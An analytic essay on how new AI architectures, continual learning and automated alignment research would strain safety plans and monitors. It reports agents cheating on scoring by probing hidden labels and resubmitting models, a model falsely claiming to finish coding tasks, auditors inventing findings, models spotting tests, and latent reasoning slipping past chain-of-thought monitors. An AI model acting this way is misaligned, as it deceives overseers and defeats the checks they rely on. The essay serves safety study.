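Core Automation has a more commercial version of the same ambition. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, founded it in 2026 with Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini models. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million. In an interview summarised by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), the founders give two main reasons for wanting a new architecture.

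Tworek's reason is that models almost stop learning when companies release them. A model can use new information in its prompt, but the space is limited and the information is gone in the next session. Developers can train the model further on new data, but this takes many examples and may destroy older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tworek instead wants the architecture itself to contain a mechanism for learning from use. If it worked, it would bring about one of the paradigm changes compared earlier, weights that keep updating in use.

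Anil's reason is that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits its computing depth. He regards the written chain of thought as a slow workaround. A looped transformer like the one OpenAI reportedly built would relieve this limit without replacing the transformer, but it would not help the model learn after release.

Knowing the current methods well doesn't make the two founders' forecasts reliable. According to 机器之心, Tworek thought in 2024 that reinforcement learning might bring human-level AI by 2025. The founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer completely, and Anil says a design is worthless in practice if it can't run efficiently on real hardware. Their eventual product might therefore differ less from current models than their criticism suggests.

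Core Automation's approach combines human-led and automated research. The company wants to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, and plans to start by automating its own research. People would choose the unfamiliar direction, and agents would do much of the work of exploring it. Tests of research agents most often find them weak at choosing the question, and this division of work would avoid that weakness.

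A third company, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $180 million to build systems that need far less training data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people learn with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models. The company is considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent.

The six-year interval in the illustration comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it already includes efforts like these. Without automation, that interval implies a 28% chance of a paradigm change within two years and 57% within five. The new money may shorten the interval. But these companies have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, and if the next large change resembles the transformer, its full advantage will show only in models bigger than these companies can train.

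## What safety plans assume about future models, and what a change would undo

Companies have to plan for safety before they know which, if any, of these searches for a successor will succeed. They can assume that future models will work much like today's and state that assumption openly, as Google DeepMind did in April 2025. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out five assumptions about how AI will develop.

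The plan concentrates on the risk that people misuse a model and the risk that a model knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. To guard against misaligned models, developers first try to train an aligned one, with AI systems helping people judge its work. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

Google DeepMind's team thinks that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it wants an "anytime" plan of measures a company could put in place at short notice. The team mostly chose measures that fit today's training pipeline. It left out foundational work that could take many years, although some of that work might offer more general guarantees. The plan therefore depends heavily on current methods.

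### The assumption that the paradigm will continue

The team defines the current paradigm so broadly that its two examples of a rival paradigm are systems that hardly learn and digital emulations of people. It considers two ways the current paradigm might not continue. If progress stalls, both the danger and much of the safety work become less relevant. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and the company would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

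*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives reasons for thinking a new paradigm is unlikely to take over, and they partly match Sakana AI's: existing chips favour current methods, and the success of those methods discourages the search for alternatives. The paper adds that most trained people have skills suited to current methods, that foundational research takes a long time to produce results, and that its team knew of no rival that came close. The first two obstacles would matter less to a company with thousands of automated researchers. As a counterpoint, the paper notes that the rising cost of training makes cheaper alternatives more attractive.

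The team looked about five years ahead, to 2030, but automation could fit much more than five years of research into that period. If research ran ten times as fast in the last year, the period would contain 4 + 10 = 14 years of research at the old pace. Evidence that a paradigm will probably last through five years of research at that pace is much weaker evidence that it will last through fourteen.

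### Smooth progress that looks abrupt on the calendar

The team also assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. It can tolerate surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. It does not assume that progress will be smooth over time, because it thinks automated research could plausibly start a runaway feedback loop.

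Progress can be smooth by one measure and abrupt by the other. Suppose, for example, that models gain two points on a capability index for every three months of research at human pace, and that a full round of safety tests takes three weeks.

| Speed of research | Days to gain two points | Points gained during one round of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 91 | 0.5 |
| 10 times as fast | 9 | 4.6 |
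| 50 times as fast | 1.8 | 23 |

All three cases lie on the same straight line on a graph of capability against research effort, but on a graph against time, the line turns sharply upward when automation begins. If research ran at 50 times the human pace, the tested model would be out of date by nearly three years of progress at the human pace.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that this could happen and proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well. If testing also became ten times as fast, the gap in the table's middle row would shrink back to half a point. The team expects AI to help both kinds of research at roughly similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as coding experiments and building datasets. It finds the longer term hard to predict. Some tests may also be hard to speed up, such as watching how a model behaves over a month of real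 use.

Safety evidence from earlier models may not apply to a later model, even one no more capable than expected, because its design can still be new, as Astra's reportedly is.

### A plan with a fallback

Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, made narrower assumptions in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagines a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will not accept a delay of more than three months. At a minimum, his plan aims to keep the company's model weights secure and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research does not get away with scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

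Hobbhahn calls his assumptions conservative. He expects no breakthroughs in safety research and no major new laws or treaties, which makes the task harder. But he also expects no change in the core architecture or training regime, which makes it easier. This last assumption is more reasonable because the plan mainly covers the period before automated research takes off. In his timeline, companies don't have 10,000 or more automated researchers until 2028.

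The one important change he allows for is that the chain of thought might become unreadable or stop reflecting the model's real reasons. While the reasoning is readable, the main defence is to monitor it closely, along with the model's actions. If it becomes unreadable, the main defence is control, a set of safeguards that should work even if the model is scheming and its written reasoning doesn't show it. In either case, the other approach is a backup.

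Hobbhahn still suggests that companies accept up to twice the cost in ordinary use, and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high, to keep reasoning readable. He admits that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might also refuse these costs. He also wanted companies to announce as soon as possible if a model's reasoning became unreadable. In Astra's case, the public heard of a possible change from a news site.

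According to *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research now prioritizes studying how scheming arises over testing for it, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". OpenAI's 2026 account of its plan for an automated researcher is less specific about future designs.

### When the reasoning leaves no text

Hobbhahn's fallback best fits a change to latent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard enough problems but only tends to on easier ones. Monitoring is more reliable when the model has to write out its reasoning, because a model with something to hide might otherwise stop doing so. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile. They urge developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when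 deciding how to train and release a model.

A rough calculation shows how a change in architecture can reduce the reasoning a model has to write down. Suppose planning an act of sabotage takes 4,800 sequential steps, and each layer can do one step. A model with 60 layers has to write at least 4,800 / 60 = 80 tokens. If it runs all its layers eight times before each token, as a looped transformer might, it needs only ten, about the length of a short sentence, and with unlimited latent reasoning it needs none.

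Developers of a looped transformer would therefore have to retest which harmful tasks the model can do without writing down its reasoning. They could cut the written reasoning short and see what the model can still do. If it could still hide a flaw in a program, an innocent-looking chain of thought would offer little reassurance on similar tasks.

If a model did all its reasoning in latent vectors, measuring the monitor's performance again would not help, because the monitor would have no written reasoning to read. Developers could infer almost nothing about the new model from the monitor's record of catching earlier ones. The most likely replacement is a probe that reads the model's vectors. Hobbhahn notes that simple probes take so little compute that a company could run thousands at once, and a probe also worked fairly well on the small latent-reasoning models that Ferreira and colleagues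 studied. But developers need good examples of the behaviour to train and check a probe, and real examples of scheming are hard to find.

Safeguards that don't depend on the model's written reasoning would still work, including limits on what the model can access and monitors that check its actions, such as the commands it runs. But the overall risk could rise a lot. Suppose one monitor reads the reasoning and misses 10% of sabotage attempts, another checks actions and misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Without the written reasoning, the miss rate rises to 30%, ten times as high. Real monitors' mistakes probably overlap more than this, in which case the increase would be smaller.

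Latent reasoning could also bring back a risk that Google DeepMind's team set aside. In principle, a model that reasons powerfully enough about the world might revise its basic concepts, and its goals might shift as a result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves this "goal drift" to future research, partly because current architectures give up long sequential reasoning for fast parallel training. The team thinks sufficiently powerful reasoning may need significant architectural innovation. Latent reasoning at scale would be such an innovation, so a company that adopted it would have to reconsider goal drift as well as replace its monitors.

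### When the weights keep changing

Google DeepMind's team also sets aside the risks of AI systems that edit their own weights. It expects automated researchers to do much the same kind of research as people for the foreseeable future. The model that Jiajun Fan and colleagues trained to repair its own damaged weights goes slightly beyond that expectation. But safety tests would face a similar problem if a company simply retrained its model every day, as in *AI 2027*, or if the model learned from its users.

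Test results apply to the weights that developers tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent trials. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

Now suppose the model changes every day and the developers can run only 300 trials a day. A clean result on one day shows, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. It makes sense to combine the 3,000 trials from ten days only if the model's behaviour stayed the same throughout, which is one of the things the developers wanted to know.

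The problem is worse if each user's copy learns separately. Suppose developers examine 3,000 random copies out of a million with a perfectly reliable test and find nothing wrong. At the same level of confidence, as many as 1,000 of the million copies could still have the flaw they were testing for.

If a model kept learning after release, developers would need to repeat their tests for dangerous abilities, because it might have learned to do things it couldn't do before. They would also need to retest whether it refuses harmful requests and recheck any probes, because the vectors the probes read may have shifted. Developers could save effort by testing after a certain amount of change rather than at fixed times, but they would need a measure of change that tracks behaviour, since a small change in the weights can sometimes have a large effect.

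Safeguards that operate while the model is working would hold up much better. A monitor can still read the model's chain of thought and check its actions each day, and access limits still apply when the weights change. Developers might have to adjust the monitors' alarm thresholds as the model's behavior changes. They can also keep a tested copy of the model and go back to it if something goes wrong.

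A company could avoid most of this by releasing the updates in batches and testing each batch first. If a full round of tests took three weeks and the company ran one round at a time, it could release about 17 tested versions a year instead of 365. Users would wait longer to benefit from what the model had learned, which might be hard to justify if a competitor didn't make its users wait.

### When new training changes the motives

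A new training regime can change what a model tries to achieve without changing its architecture or making its reasoning less readable. Recent research treats this somewhat like evolution. During reinforcement learning, attempts that score above average become more common, and so do any traits that tend to go with them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for this process called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, whereas earlier debate relied mostly on qualitative arguments. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several models and training pipelines. They aim to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can remove them.

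*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates how a trait can spread during training even if the trait itself doesn't earn the reward. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In a toy experiment, a learner chose from a small set of actions, and the reward depended on each action's hidden quality. A separate trait was correlated with that quality but did not affect the reward. The reward function stayed the same throughout, yet the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. In the same way, training might make a language model's tone more confident simply because confident answers were more often right.

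The same approach can sometimes predict what training will do before it starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) works with a behaviour's log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of outputs that show it. In the simplest form of the equation,

dL/dt = κη · g,

where t counts training batches, κη is a constant for the training recipe, and g is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. If g is negative, the behaviour becomes rarer.

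Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its outputs before reinforcement learning, so L, the log-odds of cheating, is about −4.6. If training under one reward function raises L by 4.6, the model will cheat in half of its outputs. If a different reward function lowers L by the same amount, the model will cheat in about 0.01% of them. The architecture and starting weights are identical in both cases.

The Beam model's developers fitted the constant on a single training run. They then used a related equation to predict the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, and the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. They could also predict from measurements taken before reinforcement learning whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. A developer who could do this reliably could discover a problem before the end of training.

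Such forecasts have two limits that matter for automated research. The constant g is specific to a training recipe, so a new recipe needs a new estimate, and an unfamiliar learning algorithm might not follow the equation at all. Rare behaviours are also hard to forecast because tests before training can easily miss them. If a model cheats once in a million outputs, L is about −13.8, three times as far from zero as at 1%. With the same g, bringing cheating to 50% would therefore take only three times as much training as it would from 1%. But a test of 1,000 outputs before training would have about a 0.1% chance of finding even one example.

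An AI model's motives may change without a new kind of training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare two ways of getting a high reward: reward-seeking, which means working out what earns reward and doing that, and acting well without thinking about reward. In the toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, and with enough variety it can win even if it starts out very rare. One plausible reason is that reasoning about the grader can help with many tasks, while a trick for one task helps only with that task. Research agents that built thousands of new training tasks would be making an ordinary improvement, but they might also change the AI model's motives.

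Experiments on real language models have had mixed results. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test that uses synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader and another authority, such as its users, want different things. They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, and later versions sided more with the grader. vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The replication was a project for a training course, and it doesn't show whether the results differed because of the model, the training or the experimental method. But it is a good reason not to assume that models trained differently will have the same motives.

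After a change like this, developers would have to repeat their tests of honesty, cheating and reward-seeking to find out how common each trait now is. The software for monitors and probes would still run, but the probes would need checking on the new weights. Access limits would work as before. Because so much would look the same, developers might wrongly rely on old results about motives. They may be less likely to make that mistake with a new architecture, where some of their tools would visibly stop working.

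### Tests that look only at behaviour

One reply to all three cases is that many safety tests do not depend on how a model works inside. A tester gives the model a task and watches what it does, so the same test can run on a transformer, a latent-reasoning model or something new. Developers could repeat these tests as soon as a new model was ready.

The reply is strongest for dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes that a company can argue a model is safe from misuse because it can't do certain harmful tasks. But a model's failure at those tasks shows this only if the testers got the best out of it, and they may not yet know how to do that with an unfamiliar design. The paper also raises the concern that outsiders might find a technique that makes a released model much more capable.

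Testing for hidden motives is harder. Companies increasingly use one language model to audit a new one by questioning it and putting it in many different situations. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which auditing systems in use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. In Rosu and Wang's first attempts to train a better auditor, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and added harmless models so that the auditor would not raise false alarms. With this training, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Opus 4.6 as an auditor.

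The improved auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits but only 14.0 for their realism, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1. Models can recognise unrealistic audits more easily, and when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it detected such recognition mostly with probes. If the architecture changed, developers could repeat the audit immediately, but until they had built and checked new probes, they would find it much harder to tell whether a model behaved well because it was safe or only because it knew it was being tested.

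## Handing alignment research to AI systems, and what it has achieved so far

When a model's design changes, someone has to rebuild the probes, repeat the audits and devise tests for problems that earlier models didn't have. AI companies hope AI systems will do most of this work. OpenAI had such a plan in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever and gave it four years to align superintelligent AI. According to AXRP's *24* (2023), the team would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher with human-level ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

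Companies can hand alignment research to AI systems gradually. The table below draws on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which describes an early and a late stage of automation, and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), which describes the end point he calls "hand-off".

| Degree | What AI systems do | What people do |
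|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Write and debug code | Choose questions, design experiments, interpret results |
| Delegated search | Invent and test methods to improve a given score | Choose the problem and the score, decide what the results mean |
| Agenda-setting | Choose directions, invent new measures, draft safety assessments | Review the work and allocate resources, as a funding body would |
| Hand-off | Everything, including checks on their own work | Nothing that safety or quality depends on |

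### The alignment MVP

In 2022 Leike proposed aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Developers would only need to build an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. Carlsmith's version is more demanding because it requires AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

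Carlsmith argues that an AI system that works at the level of a top researcher is a better target for alignment than a superintelligence. People who could align a superintelligence unaided could also align this less capable system, and they might manage to align it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence.

An MVP does not require hand-off, because its safety may still depend on human supervision. Carlsmith imagines people evaluating the research as it appears and stepping in only when they find a problem. This arrangement would not slow the research down, but it is safe only if people can find problems as fast as the research arrives.

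*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* uses the example of 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, to illustrate what success could bring. In three months they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work. The example assumes that the researchers are trustworthy, which is much of what a company would have to establish.

### Research that experiments can check

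Carlsmith sorts research by how well people can judge the results, which partly determines how soon AI systems can take it over. For some research, people only need to check whether a number has improved, such as how often a model cheats. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science. When researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave more widely, others could repeat the experiment, propose explanations and test them. Mathematics belongs in this group too, because people have reliable ways to check a proof.

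Carlsmith calls the remainder conceptual research. It includes identifying new threats, defining what an agent is, and planning an overall strategy. People can evaluate such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement in comparable fields such as philosophy and futurism. The label depends on how work can be checked, so Carlsmith doesn't apply it to Einstein's relativity, a great conceptual advance that experiments and mathematics could test.

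He expects AI systems to automate the checkable work first and proposes using it to develop better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, helped by AI systems that argue opposite sides of a question, could use the model to reproduce those results. If so, the method would let people judge work outside their expertise. It is less certain to work for conceptual alignment research, which often has no agreed answer to compare with.

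Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an MVP needs no major conceptual advances, but he accepts that its safety case would be partly conceptual, because someone must combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement of the risk.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Two experiments at Anthropic have had AI systems search for solutions to alignment problems. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is weaker, a small version of a problem people may face with superhuman AI. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer.

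The score was the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where "ceiling" is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they worked 800 hours in total, several times what two people could work in a week, and could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones.

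The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this to cheat. One agent changed its answer to a single question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks they found, and they advise testing the agents' ideas on separate data. When they did so, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

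People also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly. People had chosen the problem, built the datasets and defined the score as well, so Clark (2026) gave an incomplete account in *Import AI 454* by calling proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". Wen and colleagues expect that designing evaluations will become the main bottleneck.

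### Ten measurable failures

The second experiment, from August 2026, covers more familiar kinds of misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten failures out of small open models, one failure at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed methods and training data, and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark questions as training data.

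The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks. The team calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. This gives uneven progress a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, closing 81%, 81% and 1% of three gaps gives about 19% instead of 54%.

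| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape its writing | 60% |
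| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Adding claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounding sure when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The selected methods still helped when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential for improvements to carry over to new ones. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71% of its gap but only 2% of the gap on a second, and made the model worse on a third.

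Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated auditing tool that rates the worst behaviour in an invented conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The results improved for almost every failure, but less than readers might expect from the table. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the benchmark gap but scored 5.7 on Petri, about the same as a mid-ranked method.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers designed methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea, and the team then tested them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the agents' figure averages their final results over several runs, while the human figure averages all the proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human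 one. The people also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts.

The new training somewhat reduced general ability. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow precise instructions. Knowledge held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases and mathematics in seven, but instruction-following fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check was too imprecise to rule out methods that caused drops of that size. If training had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because several cases shared a starting model. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), no longer has "reliably"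 in its title and now describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

Another test came closer to handover, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Petri was used to produce both the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve and the final result, so the result probably overstates how well Sonnet 5's method works. The test also covered only the ten chosen failures.

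### Would this work on a new architecture?

Both experiments relied on existing language models, established training methods and scores that a program could compute quickly. Neither team set out to test an unfamiliar architecture, but some details of their results suggest which parts of the work would carry over to one.

The scoring should carry over best, because it depends only on behaviour. Agents could start searching for fixes as soon as developers knew how to train the new model. For four of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also tested the selected method on a model from a different developer. The method for reducing power seeking, for instance, still worked when transferred from a Llama model to one of Microsoft's Phi models. These models are all transformers, so the tests provide little evidence about larger differences in design.

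The methods themselves may be harder to transfer. The winning method for deception changed only the weights used in attention. The agent reasoned that a transformer keeps its factual knowledge mainly in the ordinary neural network within each layer, so it could change which facts the model reported without damaging the facts themselves. An architecture without attention might not have this division. Wen and colleagues also found that their agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they worked on.

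Agents working on a new architecture would also have less published research to build on. In the August experiment, 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy used one published technique. When the team removed the initial literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29%. This compares just two runs, so it is only weak evidence that progress would be slower on a design with little published research.

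The largest gap in the evidence is about failures that nobody can yet measure. If latent reasoning allowed a new kind of deception, someone would have to notice it and build a test before agents could work on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark their agents have nothing to improve. They also did not test whether their fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a new training regime might undo the fixes.

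A new architecture could also make the research agents harder to supervise. Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Anthropic would lose that reason for optimism if the agents reasoned in vectors instead of words.

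A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could repeat the August experiment on a small latent-reasoning model, give the agents no survey of work on that design, and include a failure for which the agents would have to build their own benchmark.

### How honest agents could mislead people

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that handing alignment research to AI agents could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They imagine each generation of agents helping to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. They worry that people and agents could honestly arrive at a confident assessment that is badly wrong.

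The danger comes from tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as interpreting test results. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it a chance to do serious harm. They instead measure substitutes, such as honesty on a benchmark, and must judge how well these predict the model's behaviour when real harm is possible.

Combining evidence from several studies is also difficult, because the studies may share a false assumption. Suppose a safe model would pass each of ten studies, while a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. The same results then leave the probability of scheming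 at about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. A change of architecture is an obvious way for a shared assumption to fail, since it could make ten studies of transformers misleading at once.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI systems to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. This risk can easily arise, as in the August experiment, where Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked the code for rule-breaking, and another Claude model ran and judged the Petri audits.

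Existing models do produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts. But people caught these false reports, so the test is weaker evidence that reviewers will miss important errors. Mistakes in alignment research are more dangerous than in most sciences, where later work can correct them. An overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

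### Replies to the objection

One way to avoid the problem is to give AI systems only work that can be clearly scored. Chen and colleagues defended their choice of task on these grounds, writing at first that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Their later version refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations fixed in advance. This more modest wording is justified because people still had to decide that those benchmarks measured deception or power seeking well enough. Restricting agents to scored work leaves that judgement to people, but it also rules out most of the work of setting a research agenda.

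Carlsmith's essay, written a year before the objection, suggests first using automated experiments to improve human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues take this route seriously but see obstacles. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that their skill carries over to harder ones, but they would struggle to confirm this because they cannot reliably judge the harder work. They could instead divide a hard question into easier parts, but some parts would still require judgement, and no existing method is good at recombining uncertain answers that depend on one another. The objection does not show that these open research problems cannot be solved.

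The work agents have produced so far is also somewhat reassuring. Wen and colleagues could understand their agents' methods and check them in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They expect this to change if developers train agents only on results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI-written alignment research, after human review, contains more hidden errors than human research does. Bowkis and colleagues propose a relevant experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The result would be most informative if the second team failed. If that team succeeded, it might still miss errors that nobody had planted, especially those that training had selected for being hard to notice.

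## Whether handed-over alignment work must keep up with the models

Suppose an AI system, A, has done alignment research at a company for a year. A is a transformer that reasons in English. People have checked thousands of its results and found them sound, auditors have found no hidden aims, and monitors have read its chain of thought throughout. The company then builds a more capable system, B, which reasons in vectors and keeps learning from its users. Before letting B take over A's job, the company asks A whether B is safe, and A reports that it is.

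A hasn't changed, so everything the company learned about A is still true. But the company learned it by watching A do other work, and its four reasons for trusting A don't apply equally well to the new work.

A's skill may not extend to B, because A has worked only on transformers, and so have the people who rated its work. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a proposal for leaving alignment to AI systems, one commenter imagines putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of an economy. The musician could be sincerely kind and still make terrible decisions, because a musical career doesn't test the skills needed to run an economy.

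A's motives carry over better, since its weights are the same. But judging B is A's first real chance to influence its successor's motives, and good behaviour on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about how A would use that chance.

A's checked judgements put an upper limit on its likely error rate on transformers. None of them concerned designs like B, so A's track record puts no limit on its error rate on those designs.

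People can still read A's reasoning about B, which helps them see whether A is being candid, but they can't easily check what A says about B's vectors. The problem is larger when B judges its own successor, C, because people can't read B's reasoning at all. Their trust in C then depends on their trust in B, which depends largely on one report from A.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one, its developers may have strong enough controls, or they may have good reason to trust it even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, developers may have to defer to credible AI advisors. The company in the example is using the last argument, which works only if A is credible about unfamiliar designs.

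### How fast the safety work has to go

Even a trustworthy A needs time. Let V be the number of years that people alone would need to redo the safety work for a new design, including new probes, new audits and fresh evidence. If AI makes this work *a* times as fast, it takes V/a years. As in the earlier illustration, T is the average number of years between paradigm changes at human pace, and *m* is how many times faster AI makes the research that produces them. On average, the safety work keeps up if

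V/a ≤ T/m.

If V = 2 years, T = 6 years and m = 10, all of which are guesses, a new paradigm arrives every 7.2 months on average. The safety work takes 8 months and falls behind if a = 3, but takes 4.8 months and keeps up if a = 5.

The condition can also be written as a/m ≥ V/T. In this example, safety research needs at least a third of the speed-up that the search for new paradigms gets, so AI that accelerates both equally doesn't cause a backlog, however much it accelerates them.

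Keeping up on average still leaves a lot of risk, because changes can arrive at irregular intervals. If they come at random, the chance that the next one arrives before the safety work is finished is 1 − exp(−mV/(aT)). With *a* = 5, that is about 49%. To reduce it to 10%, *a* would have to be about 32. A company could also wait until the work is finished before relying on a new design, but it would have to wait often.

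Some of the work may also be impossible to speed up, perhaps because people must watch how the system behaves in real use. Suppose that part takes three months. At m = 10, the rest of the work would have to go five times as fast for all of it to fit into 7.2 months. At m = 50, the average gap between changes is about six weeks, so no value of *a* would be enough.

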